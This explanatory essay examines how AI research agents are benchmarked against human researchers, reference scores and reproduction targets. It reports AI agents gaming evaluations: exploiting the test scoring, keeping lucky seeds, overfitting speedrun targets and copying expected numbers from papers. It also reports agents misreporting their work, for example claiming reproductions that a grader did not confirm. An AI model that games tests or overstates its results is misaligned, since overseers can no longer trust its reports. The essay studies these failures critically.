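A third claim is that agents now have better ideas than human researchers or would beat them in a fair contest. The first view is right that beating a score people reached without much effort can't support this claim. The claim gets no more support from Li and colleagues' point that the agent changed the design of a network instead of its settings. Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa, which is about the first thing most people would try, also changes the design.

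A direct test would give the older methods the same effort. For each of the 105 papers, Li and colleagues could use AutoSOTA to spend five hours improving the strongest older method in the paper's own comparison, then measure how much of the lead remained. At their reported speed, that would take about 525 hours of running time.

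## People as the bar for AI agents

The people behind the reference scores for SICK and Rideshare weren't trying for a high score. An experimenter who recruits people can avoid this problem by giving them the same task and scoring rules as the agent and telling them that the score counts. But the experimenter still has to decide how much time they get, what resources they may use, and whether the agent has to beat their average or their best result.

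### Eight hours of an expert's time

In RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the seven tasks. Agents did better than people when both had little time, but people did better when both had a lot. In a July note on measuring agents by cost, METR (2026) still considers this a good description of how agents compare with people.

Suppose an agent scores 0.5 after two hours and 0.6 after eight, while a person scores 0.1 after two hours and 0.7 after eight. The agent scores five times as high as the person at two hours but lower at eight. Most benchmarks of AI research can't show this reversal because they report either no human score or a human score at only one time limit, 8 or 40 hours.

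People start slowly partly because they have to learn the task. METR interviewed two of the most successful entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One needed about 70 hours to set a first record and spent most of that time learning the code and the submission process. The same entrant's latest record took ten minutes, though they called this unrepresentative. An expert given eight hours on an unfamiliar problem may still be learning it when the time runs out.

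Agents have the opposite problem, which METR explains by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement quickly picks the ones within reach, so a second run finds little that the first missed. That would explain why a laboratory can't double its gains by running a cheap agent twice.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Anthropic has published two larger comparisons between its Claude models and human researchers, both on AI safety problems. One, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), is about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. On the main dataset, the models predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

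The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

The score is again normalised, with 0 for matching the weak teacher and 1 for matching a student trained on correct labels. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best method scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. If, hypothetically, the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student with correct labels 80%, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

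Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperform human researchers. The two sides had quite different jobs, though.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Two people for seven days | 800 hours in total |
| Methods | Four from earlier papers | Anything they could invent |
| Starting material | The earlier papers | The people's code for the earlier methods |

The difference in hours matters less because the budgets were roughly equal. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, their time would have cost $16,800, not counting computing. The agents cost about $18,000, including computing.

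The agents' freedom to invent methods matters much more. The two authors were preparing baselines, a routine step before testing a new method, and their best baseline scored 0.23. When a human team beats its baselines, it claims to have found a better method, not to have outperformed human researchers. Supporting that second claim would have required giving people the same budget and letting them try their own ideas. The agents also had some human guidance, because each was assigned a different research direction at the start. Agents without assigned directions improved more slowly and ended with lower scores.

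The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and see the test score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Some agents exploited the scoring in other ways the team had not predicted. The 0.97 therefore includes a selection effect of unknown size.

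Tests on other data show more clearly how much of the gain is real. The team tested two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, one on checking mathematics and one on checking code, and allowed changes to the settings but not to the method. The idea that scored 0.97 worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, probably because it relies on the larger model's untrained guesses, which are worse for code. An idea that had scored well only by luck would be unlikely to work on two new datasets, so the agents found at least one method that was better than the four baselines.

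The results were weaker on a large model. The team used Anthropic's own training system to apply another of the leading ideas, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original data, to Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their implementation was at fault, since they had tried only one way of reading the model's preferences. The result also fits the work on optimisers, where advantages in small models often shrank in larger ones.

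### The average researcher or the best one

In the later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents trained small language models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, usually more than 150 times in all.

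Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. A method also gets zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

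Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea and described each method in writing, which the team then implemented. They never saw a score and couldn't revise their submissions.

Anthropic illustrates the result with the example of deception. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, and the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But the 85% averages only the best method from each run, while the 20% averages all the human ideas, including the failures. In the full report, the two best human ideas closed 68% and 51% of the gap. Since (68 + 51)/6 is 19.8, the other four must have averaged about zero.

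| Deception | Agents | People | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best method per run against average idea | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| Best method in the main run against best idea | 82% | 68% | 14 points |

The agents lead the average human idea by 65 points and the best one by 14. Anthropic also reports the smaller margin as "20% better", which is the ratio of 82 to 68. The average is the right comparison for a manager who wants to know what a randomly chosen researcher will produce in a day without feedback. Judging whether agents have overtaken human research requires a comparison with at least the best human idea, because researchers keep only the best ideas in their field.

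Human ideas scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities for only four of the seven behaviours. Of these four, deception was the closest contest. On the other three, the agents clearly beat even the best human idea.

| | Best human idea | Best agent method |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 68% | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 15% | 79% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 12% | 26% |
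| Jailbreaks | 10% | 67% |

People still do worse than the agents when only the best human idea is counted, but a score of zero or 10% may come from a small mistake that one test run would have exposed. The best human idea on deception described its training settings as "starting values to tune", and nobody tuned them. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, whereas each human idea's score is an average over three seeds.

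Another part of the study suggests that the chance to iterate mattered more than the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups ended with similar scores. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. It is equally a sign that the researchers' ideas were about as good a starting point as the agents' own, once someone could improve them. The evidence isn't clean, because the agents were free to drop a human idea after a fair try. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method share a core mechanism, which is to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without it.

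The last few points on the benchmarks may not mean much. Chen and colleagues checked some methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour and grades the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7, so the winner had no advantage over the middling method. A 14-point lead over the best human idea could easily disappear in the same test.

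According to both documents, the human comparison is not direct because the people could not iterate. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. These limits do not weaken the case that the agents cost less. The five agents took 9.7 hours to overtake the best human idea on deception. At $4 per agent-hour, that is about $194 in model use, plus the computing for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

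### A record that people keep improving

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun can revise their work as often as they like, and many have done so for more than two years. In the main version, they train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight GPUs of a given type until its loss in predicting unseen text falls to 3.28. The fastest run holds the record, and each entrant can build on the previous entrant's code. According to an April note by METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of those records introduced the optimiser Muon.

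This comes closer than any recruited group to the kind of reference the Netflix Prize had, one that many people are trying to beat. The checks are also strict. Loss varies from run to run, so the rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough repeated runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. When the organisers changed the timing rules in early 2025, they retimed the standing record, and it went from 2.933 minutes to 2.997. That 2% difference is larger than many later improvements, so comparing an old record with a new agent's time under different rules could introduce an error larger than the improvement being measured.

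METR used the contest to compare agents and people by cost. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The calculation needs a dollar cost for each 1% of training time that people save. The two interviewed entrants had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8% of the training time, or about 14 hours of work for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then raised those estimates by 58% because the model had underestimated the hours for the six known records. The adjusted estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

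Six agents then started from a record of 85.56 seconds and spent up to $10,000 each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also appeared to make progress, but their gains came from lucky runs and disappeared when METR ran their programs again. At the estimated price, $10,000 of human work would have made the training about 4% faster.

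The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted some of them. The rest were fitted too closely to the exact target; one, for example, stopped training at the first check that happened to reach 3.28. METR estimates that the acceptable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. A published record would have to pass the same review, so the fair figures for the agents are closer to 0.9% and 0.5%.

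The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true price is probably above $2,500, because the calculation leaves out about 500 additional hours that one of the two entrants reported spending over a year on thinking and talking about ideas. Those hours equal nearly a third of the 1,650 that METR estimates all contributors have worked since 2024. Underestimating the price makes people look more productive and the agents less useful than they are, but it doesn't change the finding that the agents soon ran out of improvements.

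Meanwhile, people kept improving the record used as the reference. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that three students on a Yale course set a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments. That is 5% faster than the program METR's agents had started from, which was two months' worth of records older.

### Agents against the speedrun record

A newer version of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, has entered agents in it twice. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, ahead of the human record of 2,990.

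The agents could read everything that people had submitted to the contest, and they depended on it. At one point the human record passed theirs, and they regained the lead by adding the newer human methods to their own. One technique in the winning program came from a public submission that Opus found only because the staff had restarted the agent. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In a separate round, where every idea had to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The 60-step lead is a real record, but it compares an agent building on the community's work with the community alone.

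Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, gave agents no internet access. It covers 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting more than a week. The agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human entry had a claimed result of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap ((3,290 − 2,726)/(3,290 − 2,600)). Three months earlier, 2,726 would have beaten the record by about 200 steps.

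The two ends of that scale were held to different standards. The contest had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same program needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter rule, which required the average of eight runs to clear the target by a wider margin. The human figure of 2,600 is a claim the contest had not yet confirmed. If the human program also needed 40 more steps under the stricter rule, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. The human record may also include an agent's work, since an agent held the record in May and later entrants could build on its code.

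Luck affects the ranking of the models more than it affects Fable's lead. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point. Claude Opus 5 finished at 2,920 steps and Kimi K3 at 2,930, a gap too small to rank one above the other. Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5 after the first day, and most of its final lead of 194 steps came later, in a run that lasted three times as long.

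None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, all close to published ones, and the better models stood out by how they tested those ideas. These models repeated borderline results with more seeds, went back to ideas that had failed under earlier settings, and removed parts that no longer helped. The same kind of careful work on known methods made old recommender systems competitive again, and people had already done a lot of it on the problem the agents were given.

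Another group's test looks far less favourable. Prime Intellect reports that the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days on a similar task, also without internet access, and that the agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two percentages come from tests with different starting points, time limits and models, so they don't contradict each other. A "share of human progress" therefore means little unless the progress being measured and its starting point are specified.

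### Choosing a starting point

METR suggests that a public contest used as the human reference should have fairly steady progress that is inexpensive to verify, and some record of the human effort behind it. The agent's developer should also not have trained it on the problem, though outsiders usually can't check this. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train on the speedrun.

The hardest choice is which record the agent should start from. If the record is old, later solutions may be in the agent's training data, as METR found when it started agents from a record of about five minutes. If it is recent, other agents may already have made the improvements that an agent can find. By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI system alongside a person. One of those systems discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. As more entrants use agents,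 it will become harder to find a starting record that people set without AI and that is recent enough for later solutions not to be in the agent's training data.

METR also warns that a list of records leaves out failed attempts, both human and AI-assisted. The entrants it later interviewed said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. For the four AI-assisted records, nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computing they used or how closely a person directed the agent.

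### Grading by the authors of unpublished papers

All these contests have a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues used a design without one, which they call a shadow evaluation. The researchers behind two unpublished papers graded agents' work on the same questions. The two rejected attempts were on the personalities that language models adopt and on how to detect when new data no longer resembles a model's training data.

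The more common approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference and count the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues think this is a poor measure, because reviewers have little time and often disagree. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in. In a shadow evaluation, the human authors have worked on the question for months, and the agent can't look up their answer.

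Both agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, began with ideas much like the authors' own early ones, but gave them up after small tests on data the agents had written or picked by hand. One agent had planned to spend about two days exploring three methods but settled on a single method after five hours. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The authors found some minor results interesting, and the literature reviews impressed them. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

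Several things may have inclined the graders to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way, so a different approach may have looked wrong to them. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and a member of the core team that designed it had co-written one of the two original papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems and have published the reviews and one of the agents' papers so that others can judge.

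Some evidence suggests that the verdicts were fair. The agents had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But both papers it saw were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues concede that it might reject good papers too. Giving it the two human papers would be an easy way to check.

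The human reference is also biased, because both questions came from projects that people had already turned into papers. This leaves out the questions that researchers worked on for months and dropped. The authors had far longer than six days, and no outside researcher tried the same question under the agents' deadline. More time might not have helped the agents much, though, since they had finished drafts before the original deadline and left more than half of their model budget unspent even after getting an extra day.

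## Reproduction studies: when the published result is itself in doubt

In some benchmarks, an agent has to reproduce a published result instead of beating it. The published number is the target, and an agent that can't obtain it gets little or no credit. But if nobody else can obtain the number either, the agent's failure isn't evidence that it lacks ability.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 targets, of which 20 are unreachable, and an agent reproduces 60. (These numbers are invented.) Its score is 60%, but it succeeded on 60 of the 80 reachable targets, or 75%. If u is the unreachable share, then:

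success rate on reachable targets = reported rate / (1 − u)

In practice u is hard to estimate, because the usual evidence that a target is unreachable is that somebody tried to reach it and failed, and they may have made a mistake.

### How often people succeed

The best-known human reproduction rate comes from Edward Raff, who in 2019 reported on his attempts to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he succeeded with 162 of them, or 64%. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, explains that Raff avoided the code because a paper should contain what others need to get the result, and because the code may have bugs that improve the score.

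Some of the other 93 papers may have reported results that nobody can get, while others may have been correct but too vague or too difficult for Raff to reproduce. So 64% is a useful point of comparison for agents working without code, but it isn't an upper limit.

In the PaperBench benchmark, people and AI agents tried to reproduce some of the same papers. The benchmark uses 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference, withholds the original code, and gives partial credit under marking schemes that the papers' authors helped to write. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%. If some marks were impossible to earn, that lowered both scores, so the agent's score as a share of the human one, about two thirds, is easier to interpret than 27% alone. The agents tested are now well out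 of date.

### Keeping only results that reproduce

CORE-Bench, from 2024, avoids the ambiguity by including only papers whose released code already gives the published results. The agent has to run that code, so any failure is the agent's fault. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks when the benchmark came out, and that a later one running on Claude Opus 4.1 solved 51.1%. Salunkhe and colleagues write that recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark, leaving little room for improvement.

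Near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench show that agents can run working code. The benchmark excluded papers whose code was missing or broken, so the scores don't measure how agents would do with those papers.

Alizadeh and colleagues were even stricter in building a benchmark from 54 social science papers. They ran the original code three times by hand and kept only results that were identical each time. They also added ten impossible tasks, with data or code missing, where the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced from the files. On all 221 tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 93.4% and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex scored 62.1%. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code referred to a folder on the original author's computer. These failures count against the agent because a person had already got past such obstacles.

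Both agents recognised every impossible task, where the result couldn't be checked, until the researchers also gave them the published paper. Claude Code's accuracy on those tasks then fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number out of the paper. There were ten such tasks, each run three times, so Claude Code got 11 of 30 wrong and Codex got three wrong. Across all tasks, having the paper slightly improved both agents' scores.

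### Papers as their authors left them

RECLAIM, released in September 2026, takes the opposite approach to CORE-Bench. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted them by what the authors had released. For each paper, they set one target, the result of the reported experiment that needs the least compute but still supports the central claim. One target is 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The agent gets the paper, the released files and a fixed amount of GPU time. A separate language model then grades the run from its logs and outputs, not from the agent's own report.

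| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues checked by hand that the files were available, but they acknowledge that no person ran the experiments on the same computers to confirm that the published numbers were reachable. The percentages are therefore minimum estimates of what the agents can do with a reachable target.

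From the results alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on reachable targets could be anywhere from 27% to 96%. It reproduced 27 of the 100 papers, and the successes in the table prove that at least 28 targets are reachable. Its rate is 27% if all 100 are reachable and 96% if only those 28 are.

The agents' logs suggest that the truth is much closer to the lower figure. Four agents made one attempt at each paper, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. A language model sorted most of the failures by cause. In 76 of them, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. These are the ambiguous cases, where the discrepancy could come from the agent, the seed, the hardware or the paper. Excluding them all would raise the success rate only from 18% to 23%.

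Most of the other failures involved a more obvious mistake. The most common, in 63 attempts, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment, in 38 it measured the wrong released file, and in nine it reported a number that came with the authors' code. The agents rarely ran out of computing time, since the average failed attempt used 29% of its budget.

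Even some of these failures may be partly the authors' fault. For seven papers, the released model's description or settings file contradicted the paper. When an agent makes an early mistake, its run doesn't show whether the target was reachable, so some of these failures may also involve unreachable targets.

A study of other papers from the same conference suggests that such obstacles are common. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of these papers, 87 had released code, but the agent could find code that produced every result it traced for only eight papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 1.7% of them incorrect. RECLAIM needs only one result per paper, so these findings don't mean that 92% of its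 targets are unreachable.

RECLAIM also provides little evidence about the best current agents, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. The other groups got much better results with stronger models, though on easier material.

### Assigning blame for 420 failures

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why an agent had failed. Their benchmark, SEER-Repro, was released in October and consists of 20 published studies that used SEER, a large US cancer registry. They split the findings into 2,190 small claims, for example that the average age at diagnosis for a certain breast cancer was 63. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to write its own analysis of the registry data. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's figure was within 5% of the published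 one.

The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%) and came close on another 76. The remaining 420 failed for these reasons:

| Diagnosis | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data missing or since revised | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent's mistake | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper too vague about its analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause not found | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected error in the grading | 20 | 4.8% |

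Liu and colleagues made these diagnoses by having a language model classify the failures according to a set of instructions, then checking its answers against the saved code and outputs. This is more reliable than guessing the cause from a score, but less reliable than having a cancer epidemiologist redo the failed analyses. The reviewers had also built the agent, which looks better if the failures are blamed on the data.

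Some of the categories are more reliable than others. In 212 of the 251 data cases, the necessary data was unavailable, which is fairly easy to check. Some of these gaps exist because the registry dropped Detroit from its April 2022 release, so nobody can rebuild certain groups of patients exactly from current data. The other 39 cases are less certain, because the reviewers inferred that later revisions to the data explained a mismatch. It is also hard to tell a vague paper from an agent's mistake, since a specialist might know which analysis the authors meant.

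Excluding only the 212 claims with unavailable data raises the agent's success rate from 77% to 86%. Excluding every failure that Liu and colleagues did not attribute to the agent raises it to 93%. The 77% figure would be a fair measure of the agent's ability only if their diagnoses were badly wrong.

Another 20 papers could give quite different percentages. The success rate ranged from 53.3% of claims in a study of cervical cancer to 99.5% in one of bone cancer, and a single missing table can make many claims fail together.

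### The ICML 2026 challenge

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research site alphaXiv invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. The goal, according to Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, was to reproduce the major claims of every paper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims in 19 days. By comparison, the ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for this year's reproducibility track at NeurIPS.

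An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers. It accepted every claim in 266 papers. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, or about 510.

That 23% is hard to interpret, partly because of the scoring. Under Hugging Face's (2026) published rules, a full reproduction and a full falsification each earned two points, and a small-scale reproduction earned one. Equal scores removed any incentive to favour agreement with the paper, but the rules also rewarded convincing reports of errors that didn't exist.

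The judge often accepted opposite conclusions about the same claim. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public data and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one report and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement about a setting α that could be as high as 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 and found that the statement failed. Another participant tested mostly lower values, attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence, and reported that the statement held. The judge passed both reports because it graded each one on the evidence it contained.

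Some falsifications involved no experiment. *Falsification logbook* reports that all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning are false, based on a few seconds of arithmetic with the paper's own tables and figures. For instance, the paper reported a 45% drop in performance that was 35% by the logbook's calculation. A check like this can find mistakes, but it can't show whether rerunning the experiment would reproduce the numbers in the tables.

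Salunkhe and colleagues write that the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification. Abid acknowledges that some of these falsifications were wrong. Others were correct, including those of a flawed theorem and of a paper whose code used a different loss from the one it described. Without a count of how many were correct, the 23% can't be used to estimate how many papers contain false claims.

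The cancer studies are a reason for caution. Liu and colleagues also had AI systems look for questionable choices behind 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced, and the systems flagged 55 as seriously affected. A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of the 55. For nine, a defensible alternative analysis did not overturn the finding, and the tenth needed further study.

Another audit, by the research-review company SAI, covered the 168 papers that ICML selected for talks. Jiqizhixin's *OpenAI Researcher: We No Longer Read Papers* (2026), a Chinese news report, says SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. Cheng (2026), in *AI Checks 100 Years of Papers*, also gives eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Cheng stresses that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. Common causes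 of failure were missing files and outdated software, and four papers depended on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

### Could agents repair the reference scores?

A successful reproduction is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If an independent grader confirms that an agent ran the right experiment and got the published number, the number is reachable. Benchmark makers could therefore have agents try to reproduce their reference scores, keep the scores that are confirmed, and have people check the rest.

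An agent's failure to reproduce a result is stronger evidence that the target is unreachable when the agent is more capable. In the example with 100 targets, the agent fails on 40, of which 20 are reachable and 20 are not. A second agent that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently would reproduce about 15 of those 20 reachable targets, leaving 25 that both agents fail on, 80% of them unreachable. A third such agent would raise that share to 94%. But if the first agent could reproduce only a quarter of the reachable targets, it would fail on 80 targets, and only 25% of those would be unreachable, hardly more than the 20% in the whole set.

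Real agents don't make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model may all overlook the same unstated detail, as may different models trained on similar text. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers one outside check. It uses the problems that human users reported in the code repositories of 1,149 papers as evidence of what blocks reproduction.

The agents' own reports are not reliable enough to establish whether a result was reproduced. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 but had only ten confirmed, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. The grader also makes mistakes, although it agreed fairly well with human graders. Agents sometimes copy the expected number when they can see it, so it would also be sensible to hide the published score from them.

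The cost of reproduction varies widely. An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction, but the agents tried only the cheapest suitable experiment in each paper. SAI's median cost was about $8,900 per paper, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each. A benchmark needs only one reference score from each paper, which should lower the cost, but that score often comes from the paper's largest and most expensive model.

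The best evidence so far that this can work comes from the ICML challenge. Abid reports that some of the authors the organisers contacted confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers. AutoSOTA also had to get each paper's code running before it could improve the method, though its developers had picked papers whose code was nearly ready to run.

Re-running an experiment can correct a score inflated by a lucky seed, a data leak or a bug, but it would only have confirmed the low scores of the badly tuned baselines on MovieLens 10M. To find that kind of error, an agent has to try to beat the published baseline instead of matching it.

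## Announced discoveries checked against the earlier record

Companies also announce individual discoveries by their AI systems, such as a solution to an old mathematical problem or a much faster program. The company compares the result with what people had achieved before, rather than with a benchmark's listed reference score, and outsiders check the comparison afterwards.

### What "open" meant on the Erdős site

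Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

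In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* explains that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom hadn't seen a paper that solved the problem.

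A month later, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who had run the searches, described the same ten results as "previously published solutions". The results had been judged against an outdated record, and the achievement was a good literature search. The searches were still useful, because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that others had already solved.

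### Counting the new solutions

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of what an agent can do with such a list. In December 2025 the team, led by Google DeepMind, ran the mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia checked its own answers first, and mathematicians graded the ones that passed.

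| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the agent judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers the graders could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 addressed a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. In some cases the website or Erdős's own paper had left out a condition, but more often the agent had misunderstood a technical term.

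The agent found published solutions to five of the remaining 13 problems. It solved the other eight itself, apparently for the first time, but people then found earlier solutions to four of them.

The number of apparently new solutions was once nine. Feng and colleagues say it fell only because earlier work turned up in the literature, never because of a mathematical mistake. One reduction came after they had released the paper, when Wouter van Doorn, a regular user of Bloom's site, noticed that the agent's solution to Problem 935 used a construction he had posted in November on a different problem's page. The agent hadn't opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in its training data.

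Earlier solutions can be very hard to find. Erdős Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. The answer to Problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. On Christmas morning 2025, the student Kevin Barreto announced an AI solution to Problem 333 as the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed to a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős and a co-author.

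Feng and colleagues don't think any of the four new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and they compare some of them to student exercises. They conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult. One of the four, on Problem 1051, did lead to a paper after people and AI systems generalised it together.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, counts the list's entries up to 30 June 2026. The list describes the human involvement in the first three rows below as "non-significant".

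| Contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI solution, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI solution, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI solution built on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| Joint work by people and AI | 116 |
| Literature search with AI | 77 |

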